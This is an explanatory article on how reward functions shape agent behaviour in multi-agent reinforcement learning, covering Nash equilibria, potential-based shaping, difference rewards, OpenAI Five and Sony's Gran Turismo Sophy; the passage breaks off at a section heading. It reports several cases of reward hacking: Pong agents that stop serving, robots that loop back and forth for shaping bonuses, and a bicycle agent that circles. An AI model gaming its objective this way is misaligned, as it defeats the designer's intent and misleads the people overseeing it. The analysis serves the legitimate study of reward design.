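# How reward functions and data shape what agents learn in multi-agent reinforcement learning

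## Background: several learners, several rewards

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn at the same time, by trial and error, in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a player in a video game, a simulated car or a warehouse robot. After every step the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function, which in most projects a person has written by hand. The trained agents' behaviour also depends on what the other agents do and on the experience each agent has learned from, and designers often get behaviour they did not intend.

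### One learner

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field's theory by Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), defines it as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of environment states, and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each transition from a state $s$, by an action $a$, to a next state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

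The agent's policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability with which it takes each action in each state. Its return is the sum of its future rewards, with later ones discounted by $\gamma$ per step. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the aim of learning is a policy with the largest possible expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. An agent may therefore accept a small loss now for a larger gain soon after, and it benefits from delaying a loss it cannot avoid.

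Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximising a running total of numbers. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) state this assumption in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* and warn that a poorly written reward function can produce unintended behaviour or slow learning considerably. Even a well-written reward function can be hard to learn from. In chess, a player who is rewarded only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, has to work out which of several dozen moves led to the result.

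One widely used method of learning is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

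Here $\alpha$ is the size of the correction. With finitely many states and actions, and a suitable schedule for $\alpha$, the estimates provably converge to the true values. A Deep Q-Network replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which lets an agent learn from raw screen images, but no such proof covers the network version. The proof for the table also assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, which is no longer true when there is a second learner.

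### Several learners

The model for several agents is the Markov game, also known as the stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 and Michael Littman took it up for learning agents in 1994. It remains the usual starting point: *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) opens its technical part with a version of the same definition. Zhang and colleagues write a Markov game as

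$$\left(\mathcal{N}, S, \{A^i\}_{i \in \mathcal{N}}, P, \{R^i\}_{i \in \mathcal{N}}, \gamma\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions $A^i$ and its own reward function $R^i$. All agents act at once, and their choices together form a joint action $a_t$. Both the next state and every agent's reward depend on that joint action. Agent $i$ therefore tries to make the following quantity large:

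$$V^i_{\pi^i,\pi^{-i}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r^i_0 + \gamma r^i_1 + \gamma^2 r^i_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the reward that $R^i$ gives agent $i$ at step $t$, $s$ is the starting state, and $\pi^{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. Agent $i$ controls only $\pi^i$, but its return also depends on $\pi^{-i}$. An agent therefore generally has no single best policy, only best responses, which are policies that maximize its return against particular policies of the others.

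Maisonhaute and colleagues use Rock-Paper-Scissors to explain non-stationarity, also called the moving-target problem. If one player always chooses Rock, the other's best response is Paper. Once the Rock player has lost often enough to change its habits, Paper is no longer the best response, even though the rules are the same. Every agent treats the others as part of its environment, and they keep changing, so the same action in the same state brings different rewards at different times. An agent that ignores this and runs an ordinary single-agent method is called an independent learner. According to Zhang and colleagues, independent learners may fail to converge, although they often do well enough in practice.

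One could avoid the problem by training a single controller that picks every agent's actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the field's first full textbook, describes two drawbacks of this approach. The controller needs one reward to maximise, so the designer must first merge the agents' separate rewards into a single number, and how to do this is contentious unless the rewards are identical. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has ten actions, $N$ agents have $10^N$ combinations.

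Agents that share one reward face the problem of credit assignment, which is working out whose actions caused a shared result. Suppose two robots gather objects and both receive +1 whenever either of them picks one up. Robot A sees an object and drives away from it just as robot B picks up another. Robot A still receives +1, so it learns to drive away from objects.

### Kinds of game, and what counts as a solution

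Researchers sort Markov games by how the agents' reward functions are related. In a cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function, $R^1 = R^2 = \dots = R^N$. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls a game mixed-motive if agents have individual rewards and incentives both to cooperate and to compete. In road traffic, for example, drivers compete for space but share an interest in not crashing.

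Whether a multi-agent task is cooperative depends on its rewards, not its setting. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources under a small penalty for each time step. If both agents are rewarded for every pickup, the best plan is to divide the area between them and finish quickly. If each agent is rewarded only for its own pickups, it can gain more by rushing for a resource next to its rival and leaving nearer ones for later, even though collecting everything then takes longer.

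The usual notion of a solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, the policies $\pi^{*}$ form an equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi^i$,

$$V^i_{\pi^{i,*},\pi^{-i,*}}(s) \ge V^i_{\pi^i,\pi^{-i,*}}(s)$$

Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has at least one equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues report that there is no known efficient algorithm for computing equilibria in general, despite decades of work on the class of problems to which this one belongs. An equilibrium is also not necessarily good for any of the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, even though both would earn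 more if they both cooperated.

A game can also have several equilibria. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver must keep left or right. If both make the same choice, they pass safely and each gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, each gets 0.

| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Car A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both keeping left is an equilibrium, since a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason. In the third equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin. If A keeps left with probability $p$, then B expects $p$ from keeping left and $1-p$ from keeping right, and these are equal only at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Each driver then gets an average reward of one half. We can dismiss the coin toss because it is worse for both drivers, but we can't choose between left and right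 this way because both give the same rewards.

The two cars have identical interests and a flawless reward function, but what they end up doing still depends on how learning happens to go. If car A keeps left slightly more than half the time in the early rounds, left becomes B's best response. B's shift to the left then makes left more rewarding for A, and both cars settle on it. A second training run with different random numbers may end on the right. Either result is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate. If a car from a left-hand run meets one from a right-hand run, both score 0, although each coordinated perfectly with its own training partner.

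If the designer raises the reward for both cars keeping right to 2 each, both keeping left is still an equilibrium, because a car that switches alone still gets 0. That outcome is harder to reach, though, because A must now keep left more than two-thirds of the time before left becomes B's best response. Albrecht and colleagues list equilibrium selection, the problem of which equilibrium the learners settle on, among the main challenges of the field.

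Self-play is the practice of training an agent against or alongside copies of itself. Maisonhaute and colleagues distinguish a strict sense, in which all players share one policy, from a looser sense, in which they share only a learning algorithm and each develops its own policy. Both are practical because nobody needs to supply opponents or recordings. Albrecht and colleagues describe learning in general as a loop in which an algorithm uses the current policies and the record of past play to produce new policies, which then generate more play. In self-play, the learners themselves generate everything in that record. Two cars trained this way never meet an outside driver, so they cannot learn from experience which side of the road other people drive on.

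### Pong with an adjustable reward

An early experiment with deep networks shows how much changing one number in the reward can change behaviour. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained a separate Deep Q-Network to control each paddle in the Atari game *Pong*, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth across a screen. Each network took the screen image as input and received its own reward. It could move its paddle up, move it down, hold still, or "fire", which serves the ball after a point. The two networks exchanged no information and learned independently with the same algorithm, so this was self-play in the looser sense. Training ran for 50 rounds of 250,000 time steps each.

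Between experiments, the group changed only $\rho$, the reward for the player who scored, using nine values from +1 down to −1. A player who missed the ball always received −1.

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Left player's reward** | $\rho$ | −1 |
| **Right player's reward** | −1 | $\rho$ |

At $\rho = 1$ this is ordinary *Pong*, a competitive game in which the rewards sum to zero. At $\rho = -1$ both players lose 1 whenever the ball goes out, whoever missed it, and the game is fully cooperative. Everything in between is mixed-motive. After training, the group let each pair of networks play ten games and counted events. Seven of the nine settings came out as follows, with the spread over the ten games:

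| Reward for scoring, $\rho$ | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 ± 0.5 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 ± 0.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 ± 535 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 ± 543 | 0.01 | 393 |

Agents at the two endpoints behaved as expected. Competitive agents played angled shots off the walls and served quickly. Cooperative agents sent the ball straight across, and in some rallies both paddles settled at the upper edge of the screen and passed it back and forth horizontally almost indefinitely. Staying at the edge helped because a small share of each agent's actions was random, and a paddle there can drift in only one direction.

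Rally length changed unevenly between the endpoints, falling before it rose sharply. Lowering $\rho$ from 1 to 0.5 had almost no effect. Lowering it further made rallies shorter, although more cooperative rewards are supposed to make them longer. At −0.5, where both players are already penalised whenever the ball goes out, rallies were still shorter than in the purely competitive game. Between −0.5 and −0.75, the average rose more than sixtyfold. The spreads at the bottom of the table are very large because the agents reached a particular strategy only some of the time.

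Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) explain much of this pattern in the journal version, also called *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*. For any $\rho$ below 0, two skilled players do best by keeping the ball alive forever. But a player who expects the rally to end soon does better to score, because scoring gives a reward of $\rho$ and missing gives −1. The difference, $1 + \rho$, is the remaining incentive to compete. It is 0.5 at $\rho = -0.5$ and reaches zero only at $\rho = -1$. Early in training, agents are too clumsy to have many long rallies, so they have little chance to learn that long rallies lead to higher rewards. The agents reliably learned to keep the ball alive only when $\rho$ was near −1, although this was the best strategy at every negative setting.

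The last column of the results shows that with $\rho$ at 0 or below, the agents learned not to serve. Each point can then bring only a loss or, at best, nothing, and no one loses anything while the ball is out of play. During the test games, one action in a hundred was random, and one in four of those would be "fire", so an agent that never serves on purpose should take about 400 frames to serve by accident. The average waits at $\rho \le 0$ are near that figure, except for a longer and very variable wait at −0.75. The group wanted agents that keep the ball in play for as long as possible. The agents do this once play has begun, but they avoid starting it. Refusing to serve is the correct policy under that reward function, so this is a harmless case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

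It is less clear how far the exact numbers can be trusted. The spreads come from ten games between the same trained networks, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. Changing $\rho$ also changes the size of the rewards as well as their meaning, since the magnitudes of the two possible rewards add up to 2 at $\rho = \pm 1$ but only 1 at $\rho = 0$. For the 2017 version, the group rescaled the rewards to make the learning signal equally strong in every setting. Wall bounces then stayed about equally high from $\rho = 1$ down to 0 and declined only below that, without the odd peak at 0.25 in the earlier results. Rallies still lengthened abruptly near full cooperation, and the agents still avoided serving.

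The learning algorithm also affected the outcome. In the competitive game, two equally good players should expect a return of about zero, but both networks usually predicted around 0.5. Q-learning is known to overestimate in this way. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that more accurate estimates might have produced cooperation at higher values of $\rho$. If so, the value of $\rho$ at which behaviour changes would depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

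The 2017 version adds a comparison of two networks trained under the ordinary *Pong* reward, one against another learner and the other against the opponent built into the game. The network trained against a learner beat the other by 21 to 2 on average. It also beat three of four simple hand-written opponents and lost narrowly to the strongest, while the other network lost to all four. Tampuu and colleagues found that the losing network had specialised in exploiting a weakness of the built-in opponent, a skill that was no use against other opponents.

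*Pong* is an easy case for independent learning. A later comparison, *Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments*, found that independent Deep Q-Networks were still one of the two best methods in the game, ahead of several designed for multiple agents. It attributed this to how much *Pong* depends on quick reactions. In tasks with both teammates and opponents, independent learners failed to learn to cooperate with their teammates.

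Researchers have drawn different lessons from such results, and they propose four ways to get the behaviour they want. The first is to write the behaviour into the reward term by term, often with reward shaping, which rewards agents for intermediate steps. The second is to reward only the outcome, such as winning or arriving safely, and let the agents learn how to achieve it. The third is to fit a policy to recordings of people and train the agents to stay close to it, so that they pick up human conventions that the reward doesn't specify. The fourth is to describe the goal in ordinary language and have a language model write the reward function.

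## The case for writing the wanted behaviour into the reward

The main argument for rewarding more than just success is that an untrained agent rarely succeeds by accident. Suppose a robot picks at random among four moves and needs 20 correct moves in a row to reach its goal. It will get there about once in a trillion attempts, since $4^{20} \approx 10^{12}$. Until it first succeeds, a reward for reaching the goal gives it nothing to learn from. Two robots that must each make ten correct moves to finish a joint task face the same odds.

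The designer usually knows quite a lot about the task. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that choosing which features of the environment the agent observes already takes knowledge of the problem. The designer can put the same knowledge into the reward, for example as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. Extra terms can also cover behaviour that the outcome reward ignores. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for arriving on time gets the full reward even if it scrapes parked cars on the way.

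### A loop that pays better than the goal

The danger is that the extra terms may be worth more to the agent than the task. Take a corridor in which a robot starts five steps from its goal. Reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the episode, which is one attempt at the task. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 for every step towards the goal and charges nothing for stepping back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that walks straight to the goal earns about 14.5 after discounting. A robot that steps forward and back forever collects the bonus on every second step:

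$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{0.0199} \approx 50.3$$

The robot gets more than three times as much reward from the loop as from the task, so it will stay in the corridor for good if it learns well, though a poor learner might still walk to the goal. Staying in the loop is reward hacking, and a better learning algorithm makes it more likely because the fault is in the reward.

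The designer could raise the reward for the goal to 50, which would be just enough in this corridor. But the value of the loop depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the loop is worth about 500, so raising the discount factor later would bring the problem back.

Devlin recounts a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a target. They gave it extra reward for staying balanced. The agent then got more reward by riding in circles than by riding to the target, and it never reached the target.

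### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses roughly the same amount when it moves back. The $\gamma$ here must be the learner's discount factor.

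To see why this removes the loop, add up the extra rewards along any endless sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence where it starts. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy and doesn't change which policy is best.

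In the corridor, let the potential be minus the number of steps left to the goal, so that it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now pays $0.99 \times (-4) + 5 = 1.04$, and stepping back from there costs 0.95. Standing still pays 0.05 per step, which looks like a flaw but adds up to the same 5 as everything else:

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 1 per step forward | With potential-based shaping |
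|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The last column is the first column plus 5. The robot still gets a reward for each step towards the goal, but it can no longer do well by collecting those rewards alone.

Finite episodes need one more condition. If an episode has $H$ steps, no later term cancels the final potential, so the sum contains an extra term $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H)$. The agent can influence which state it ends in, so this term can change which policy is best. Devlin's solution, which goes back to the 1999 paper, is to give every final state a potential of zero. The goal in the corridor already has zero potential.

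Shaping of this kind can be understood as a first guess. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a fixed potential function has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as starting its table of estimates at $\Phi(s)$ instead of zero, and Devlin extended the proof to several agents. A good guess speeds up a single agent's learning and a bad one slows it down, but the agent reaches an optimal policy either way if the usual conditions for Q-learning hold.

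### Several agents: the same equilibria, but perhaps a different one

Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to Markov games in 2011. In their proof, they fix the policies of all agents except agent $i$. For any sequence of events, agent $i$'s return with shaping is its return without shaping minus $\Phi(s_0)$. The ranking of its policies therefore stays the same, as do its best responses, so shaping neither creates nor removes an equilibrium. This holds whether one agent or every agent receives shaping.

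The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Shaping changes how an agent explores early in training, which changes what the others experience and learn. A single agent recovers from a bad first guess, but the same mistake may lead a group to a different equilibrium.

Devlin demonstrated this in a small game for two agents with two actions each. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe state, which gives a reward of 5, or to a risky one, where the agents receive 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Choosing the safe state is an equilibrium, and so is choosing the risky state and then matching actions. Choosing the risky state and failing to match is not, because the first agent would do better to open with the safe move. Agents that are still choosing at random match only half the time, so at first the risky state gives an average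 reward of 0 and the safe one looks better.

Each group of Q-learning agents played 500 episodes, and Devlin repeated every experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents learned to earn the reward of 10 less than ten per cent of the time. Potentials that favoured matching raised this share considerably, and potentials that favoured the safe state made the agents play safe every time. Devlin also tried to mislead agents by giving the −10 state the highest potential. These agents never learned to mismatch, and on average they did better than those encouraged to match, because the misleading potentials drew them into the risky state, where they discovered the reward of 10. Potentials that changed at random throughout training never produced mismatching agents either.

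Mannion, Devlin and colleagues warn in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a group with an unsuitable potential function can end up with worse joint behaviour than a group without shaping. Because potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, it also cannot make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. A designer who wants behaviour that is not an equilibrium of the original game has to change the game by adding rewards that do not cancel.

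### Credit assignment and difference rewards

Shaping gives agents earlier feedback, but it does not solve the problem of credit assignment in a team. Mannion and colleagues distinguish two common ways to reward a team. A global reward gives every agent the whole team's score, which makes credit assignment difficult. A local reward depends only on the part of the system that the agent can observe directly, so an agent may improve its own part at the others' expense.

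The difference reward is a third option, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed from 1999 onwards. It compares the team's score with what the score would have been without the agent:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ describes the situation, including what every agent is doing; $G$ is the team's score; and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without agent $i$.

Suppose three robots have to cover two landmarks, A and B, and $G$ counts the landmarks with at least one robot on them. Robots 1 and 2 stand on A, and robot 3 stands on B, so $G = 2$. Without robot 1, robot 2 would still cover A, so robot 1's difference reward is $2 - 2 = 0$. Robot 2's difference reward is also 0, because robot 1 would still cover A without it. Without robot 3, no robot would cover B, so robot 3's difference reward is $2 - 1 = 1$.

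| Reward | Robot 1 (on A) | Robot 2 (on A) | Robot 3 (on B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global: landmarks covered | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Local: 1 for standing on a landmark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two zeros mean that either robot on A could leave without lowering the team's score, but not both. If robot 1 leaves, robot 2 alone covers A, and its difference reward rises to 1. Difference rewards also do not divide the team's score into shares. Here they add up to 1, although the team covers two landmarks.

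The advantage is easier to see if all three robots start on A. Under the local reward, each already earns 1, so none has a reason to move to B. Under the global reward, a robot that moves to B raises everyone's reward from 1 to 2, so the two that stayed may wrongly learn that staying on A was a good idea. Under the difference reward, only the robot that moved gains, going from 0 to 1. Because $G(z_{-i})$ does not depend on what robot $i$ does, any change in its behaviour changes $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount, so whatever raises its own reward also raises the team's.

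Devlin describes a traffic problem from Tumer and Wolpert in which six drivers can choose between two routes. Each route passes through one town where each driver's cost is 10 times the number of drivers passing through, and another where it is 50 plus that number. With three drivers on each route, each driver's total cost is $30 + 53 = 83$. A third route is then created by adding a link between the two towns where the cost is 10 times the number of drivers. Using the link costs each driver 10 plus the number of drivers on it. If each driver minimises only its own cost, two drivers end up on each of the three routes, and each driver's total cost rises to 92. This is the Braess paradox, in which an extra road makes every driver worse off. Tumer and Wolpert avoided it by rewarding each driver according to the difference it made to the total cost across all drivers.

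The drawback is that someone has to work out what the score would have been without the agent. In the landmark example, this takes only a quick count. In a complicated environment, it may require a second simulation or an assumption about what the agent would have done by default.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 between 2018 and 2019, shows what a detailed reward looked like at full scale. Two teams of five players each control a character called a hero and try to destroy the main building in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions per hero. All five heroes ran on copies of the same neural network, which trained mostly against itself. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list 21 reward terms, including these:

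| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining a unit of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Change in health, as a share of the maximum | 2 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
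| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | That hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. The penalty reduces the total reward to what the designers thought a kill was worth. It is therefore hard to judge a single weight without knowing the others.

Three further rules changed these numbers before they reached the learner. One reduced most rewards as the game went on. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so the later stages produce more reward of every kind, and without a correction the agents would have learned mainly from those stages. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 40 minutes, a barracks was worth about 0.8 instead of 6.

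Another rule subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, which made every term of the reward zero-sum. If both teams collected gold at the same rate, their rewards for it cancelled out.

The remaining rule, which OpenAI called team spirit, dealt with credit assignment. If hero $i$ has earned $\rho_i$ and the team average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

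where $\tau$ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. At $\tau = 0$ it keeps the whole reward, at $\tau = 0.5$ it receives 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, and at $\tau = 1$ all five receive 0.2. The designers ultimately wanted $\tau = 1$, because only the team's success counts. They used lower values early in training, when each hero still had to learn basic skills and needed a clear signal about its own actions, and raised the value later.

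Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they state that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero that loses gold keeps the reward it got for gaining it, whereas under potential-based shaping it would lose that reward too. The agents still played extremely well. In April 2019 they beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. They then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 public games, although opponents had abandoned over 40 per cent of the games counted as wins.

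To test how much the extra terms mattered, OpenAI ran a smaller experiment in which it trained agents only on winning and losing. They reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play rates 0, a simple hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. These agents learned much more slowly than agents with the full reward and played the opening less well, but they had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. Outcome rewards were therefore frequent enough to learn from in Dota 2. One reason may be that when an agent plays a copy of itself, one side wins every game, so every game ends with a reward, unlike every attempt by the robot that needs 20 correct moves.

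The two groups of agents also differed in their planning horizon. Agents with the full reward had a horizon of 180 seconds, so rewards further away than that counted for little. A win 45 minutes ahead is fifteen horizons away and was discounted to less than a millionth of its value, so these agents learned the opening almost entirely from the other reward terms. OpenAI had to extend the horizon to an hour for the agents that learned only from wins and losses.

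### Gran Turismo Sophy

OpenAI's extra terms mostly rewarded intermediate steps towards winning. Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from Sony AI that Wurman and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2022, had to race fairly as well as win. Drivers must not cause avoidable collisions, but in real races human stewards decide who was at fault, and there is no formula for their judgement.

The designers rewarded progress along the track and overtaking, and penalised leaving the track, hitting walls and sliding. They used several collision penalties as a substitute for sportsmanship. One applied to any contact with another car, whoever caused it. Others applied to hitting a car from behind and to contact that stewards would probably consider unsporting.

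Sophy lost its first team event against leading human drivers in July 2021. Sony AI then made small changes to the rewards, enlarged the network, and improved the training and the range of practice opponents. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 points to 52. Since so much changed at once, the result doesn't show how much the revised rewards contributed.

### Penalties in a simulated factory

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, studied penalties more systematically, by adding them separately and together. Their simulated factory is a grid of five by five machines. Each agent carries an item from the entrance to several machines and then to the exit, within 50 steps. Most positions have room for only one agent, so the agents get in each other's way. The full reward had these terms:

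| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishing a processing task | 1 |
| Each step | −0.1 |
| Using the wrong machine | −0.2 |
| Leaving the marked paths | −0.1 |
| Colliding with another agent | −0.4 |
| Acting during an emergency signal | −1 |

The agents learned nothing useful when they received only a reward of 5 for a finished item and a penalty for each step. They learned the job when they were rewarded for each finished task instead. They still broke the other rules, although this never helped them, because a wrong machine does nothing and a blocked agent stays where it is. Small penalties stopped four agents from using wrong machines and leaving the paths, but preventing collisions took a larger one. With all three penalties, the agents broke far fewer rules and finished just as quickly.

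Ritz and colleagues also tried three learning algorithms with eight agents. With all three, the same penalties still reduced violations, but the agents took longer to finish. The researchers then started training with only the basic terms and the path penalty, and added the others once the agents had learned the job. Agents trained with Independent Deep Q-Networks, which learn from individual rewards, ended up nearly as compliant as with the full reward from the start and almost as fast as without penalties. The other two algorithms, which use a shared reward, benefited less, and one was hardly faster than before.

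The timing of the penalties mattered most in the emergency test, where agents must freeze even though moving would let them finish sooner. Six agents that faced every penalty from the start obeyed the signal but failed to finish within 50 steps. Agents that learned the job first and faced the same penalties later obeyed the signal and finished in time. Ritz and colleagues suggest that some penalties discourage exploration if they are introduced too early.

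These penalties are an example of rewards meant to change the game. Ritz and colleagues took the idea of potential differences from potential-based shaping but used no separate task reward, so there was no original reward whose equilibria the shaping could have preserved.

### Learning the extra terms automatically

Researchers have tried to automate the choice of these terms and weights, either with a language model that writes the reward or with a program that learns extra rewards during training. Abboud and Gal (2026) take the second approach in *ARMS* and try to keep the equilibria of the original game. Their method alternates between two phases. In one, the agents learn from the current version of an artificial reward, which a neural network produces. In the other, the program takes pairs of short recordings from training and adjusts the network so that its reward ranks each pair in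 the same order as the original reward. The network produces a reward at every step, even if the original reward is rare.

The accompanying theorem holds the other agents' policies fixed, as Devlin and Kudenko's proof does. If the artificial reward ranks all of an agent's possible histories exactly as the original reward does, the agent has the same best responses under both. If this is true for every agent, the equilibria are also the same.

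The theorem also requires that nothing happens by chance, because two rewards that rank outcomes identically can still rank gambles differently. Suppose one reward values three outcomes at 0, 6 and 10, and another values them at 0, 1 and 10. An agent can either take the middle outcome for certain or toss a coin between the other two, which is worth 5 on average. With the first reward it takes the certain outcome, and with the second it takes the coin toss. Because trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and a network learns the ranking only approximately, the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee the result.

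Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on robots that had to reach a series of goals on a crowded grid. A route planner marked waypoints for each robot. Each waypoint a robot moved onto added 0.01 to its reward, but the robots received their accumulated reward only every 20 steps. With 16 robots and one of the two learning algorithms, those trained with ARMS collected a total reward of about 2,156. Robots with a hand-written potential based on distance collected 1,307, and robots without shaping collected 1,213. The advantage of ARMS disappeared when robots received the waypoint reward immediately.

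However, the high-scoring robots hardly ever reached their goals. With the exploration setting used for these figures, a group of 16 together reached about one goal every two episodes. Many had learned to step back and forth, collecting the waypoint reward on every second move, as in the corridor loop. The original reward already had this flaw, because it rewarded moving onto a waypoint and did not penalise moving off it. Automatic shaping that preserves a reward's equilibria preserves such flaws too, so the robots still learned the loop.

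Much more random exploration during training helped the same 16 robots reach about eight goals per episode, although the number varied widely between test runs. At this setting, ARMS robots also collided less on 50 maps they had not seen. Groups of 32 had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 for robots trained with the hand-written potential and 7.8 for those trained without shaping. Abboud and Gal give goal counts only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether the other robots reached more goals or fewer.

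A learned reward also changes while the agents are learning from it. Devlin proved that potentials can change during training without affecting the equilibria, provided each potential is evaluated when the agent visits the state. Many modern systems complicate this by storing experience and reusing it later, when the potential may have changed. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods with changing rewards and considers it an open question how fast a reward can change before it destabilises the learner.

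### Labour, brittleness and correction

Critics object that detailed rewards take a lot of work and break easily, and several of these examples support that objection. OpenAI Five needed 21 terms, some of which existed only to correct others. In the factory, penalties that did no harm with four agents slowed eight agents down. And since agents respond to the sum of all terms, changing one may mean revisiting the rest.

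Defenders reply that people can read a written reward and correct it. If a robot paces up and down a corridor, its designer can find the bonus for stepping forward and add a penalty for stepping back. Writing the reward may also take less work than it seems. Berner and colleagues wrote theirs once, at the start of the project, from what team members knew about the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. Ritz and colleagues kept their penalties and just introduced them later.

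The forum post *jsevillamol's shortform* argues that OpenAI Five performed well despite a seriously buggy reward function, which suggests that agents can sometimes tolerate errors in a reward. This is one anecdote without measurements, and it also points to a risk. If agents can perform well under a faulty reward, their designers may not notice the fault. Being able to read the reward helps only if someone knows what to look for. For example, a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal looks harmless until someone adds up the rewards around the loop or watches the robot.

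## The case for rewarding only the outcome

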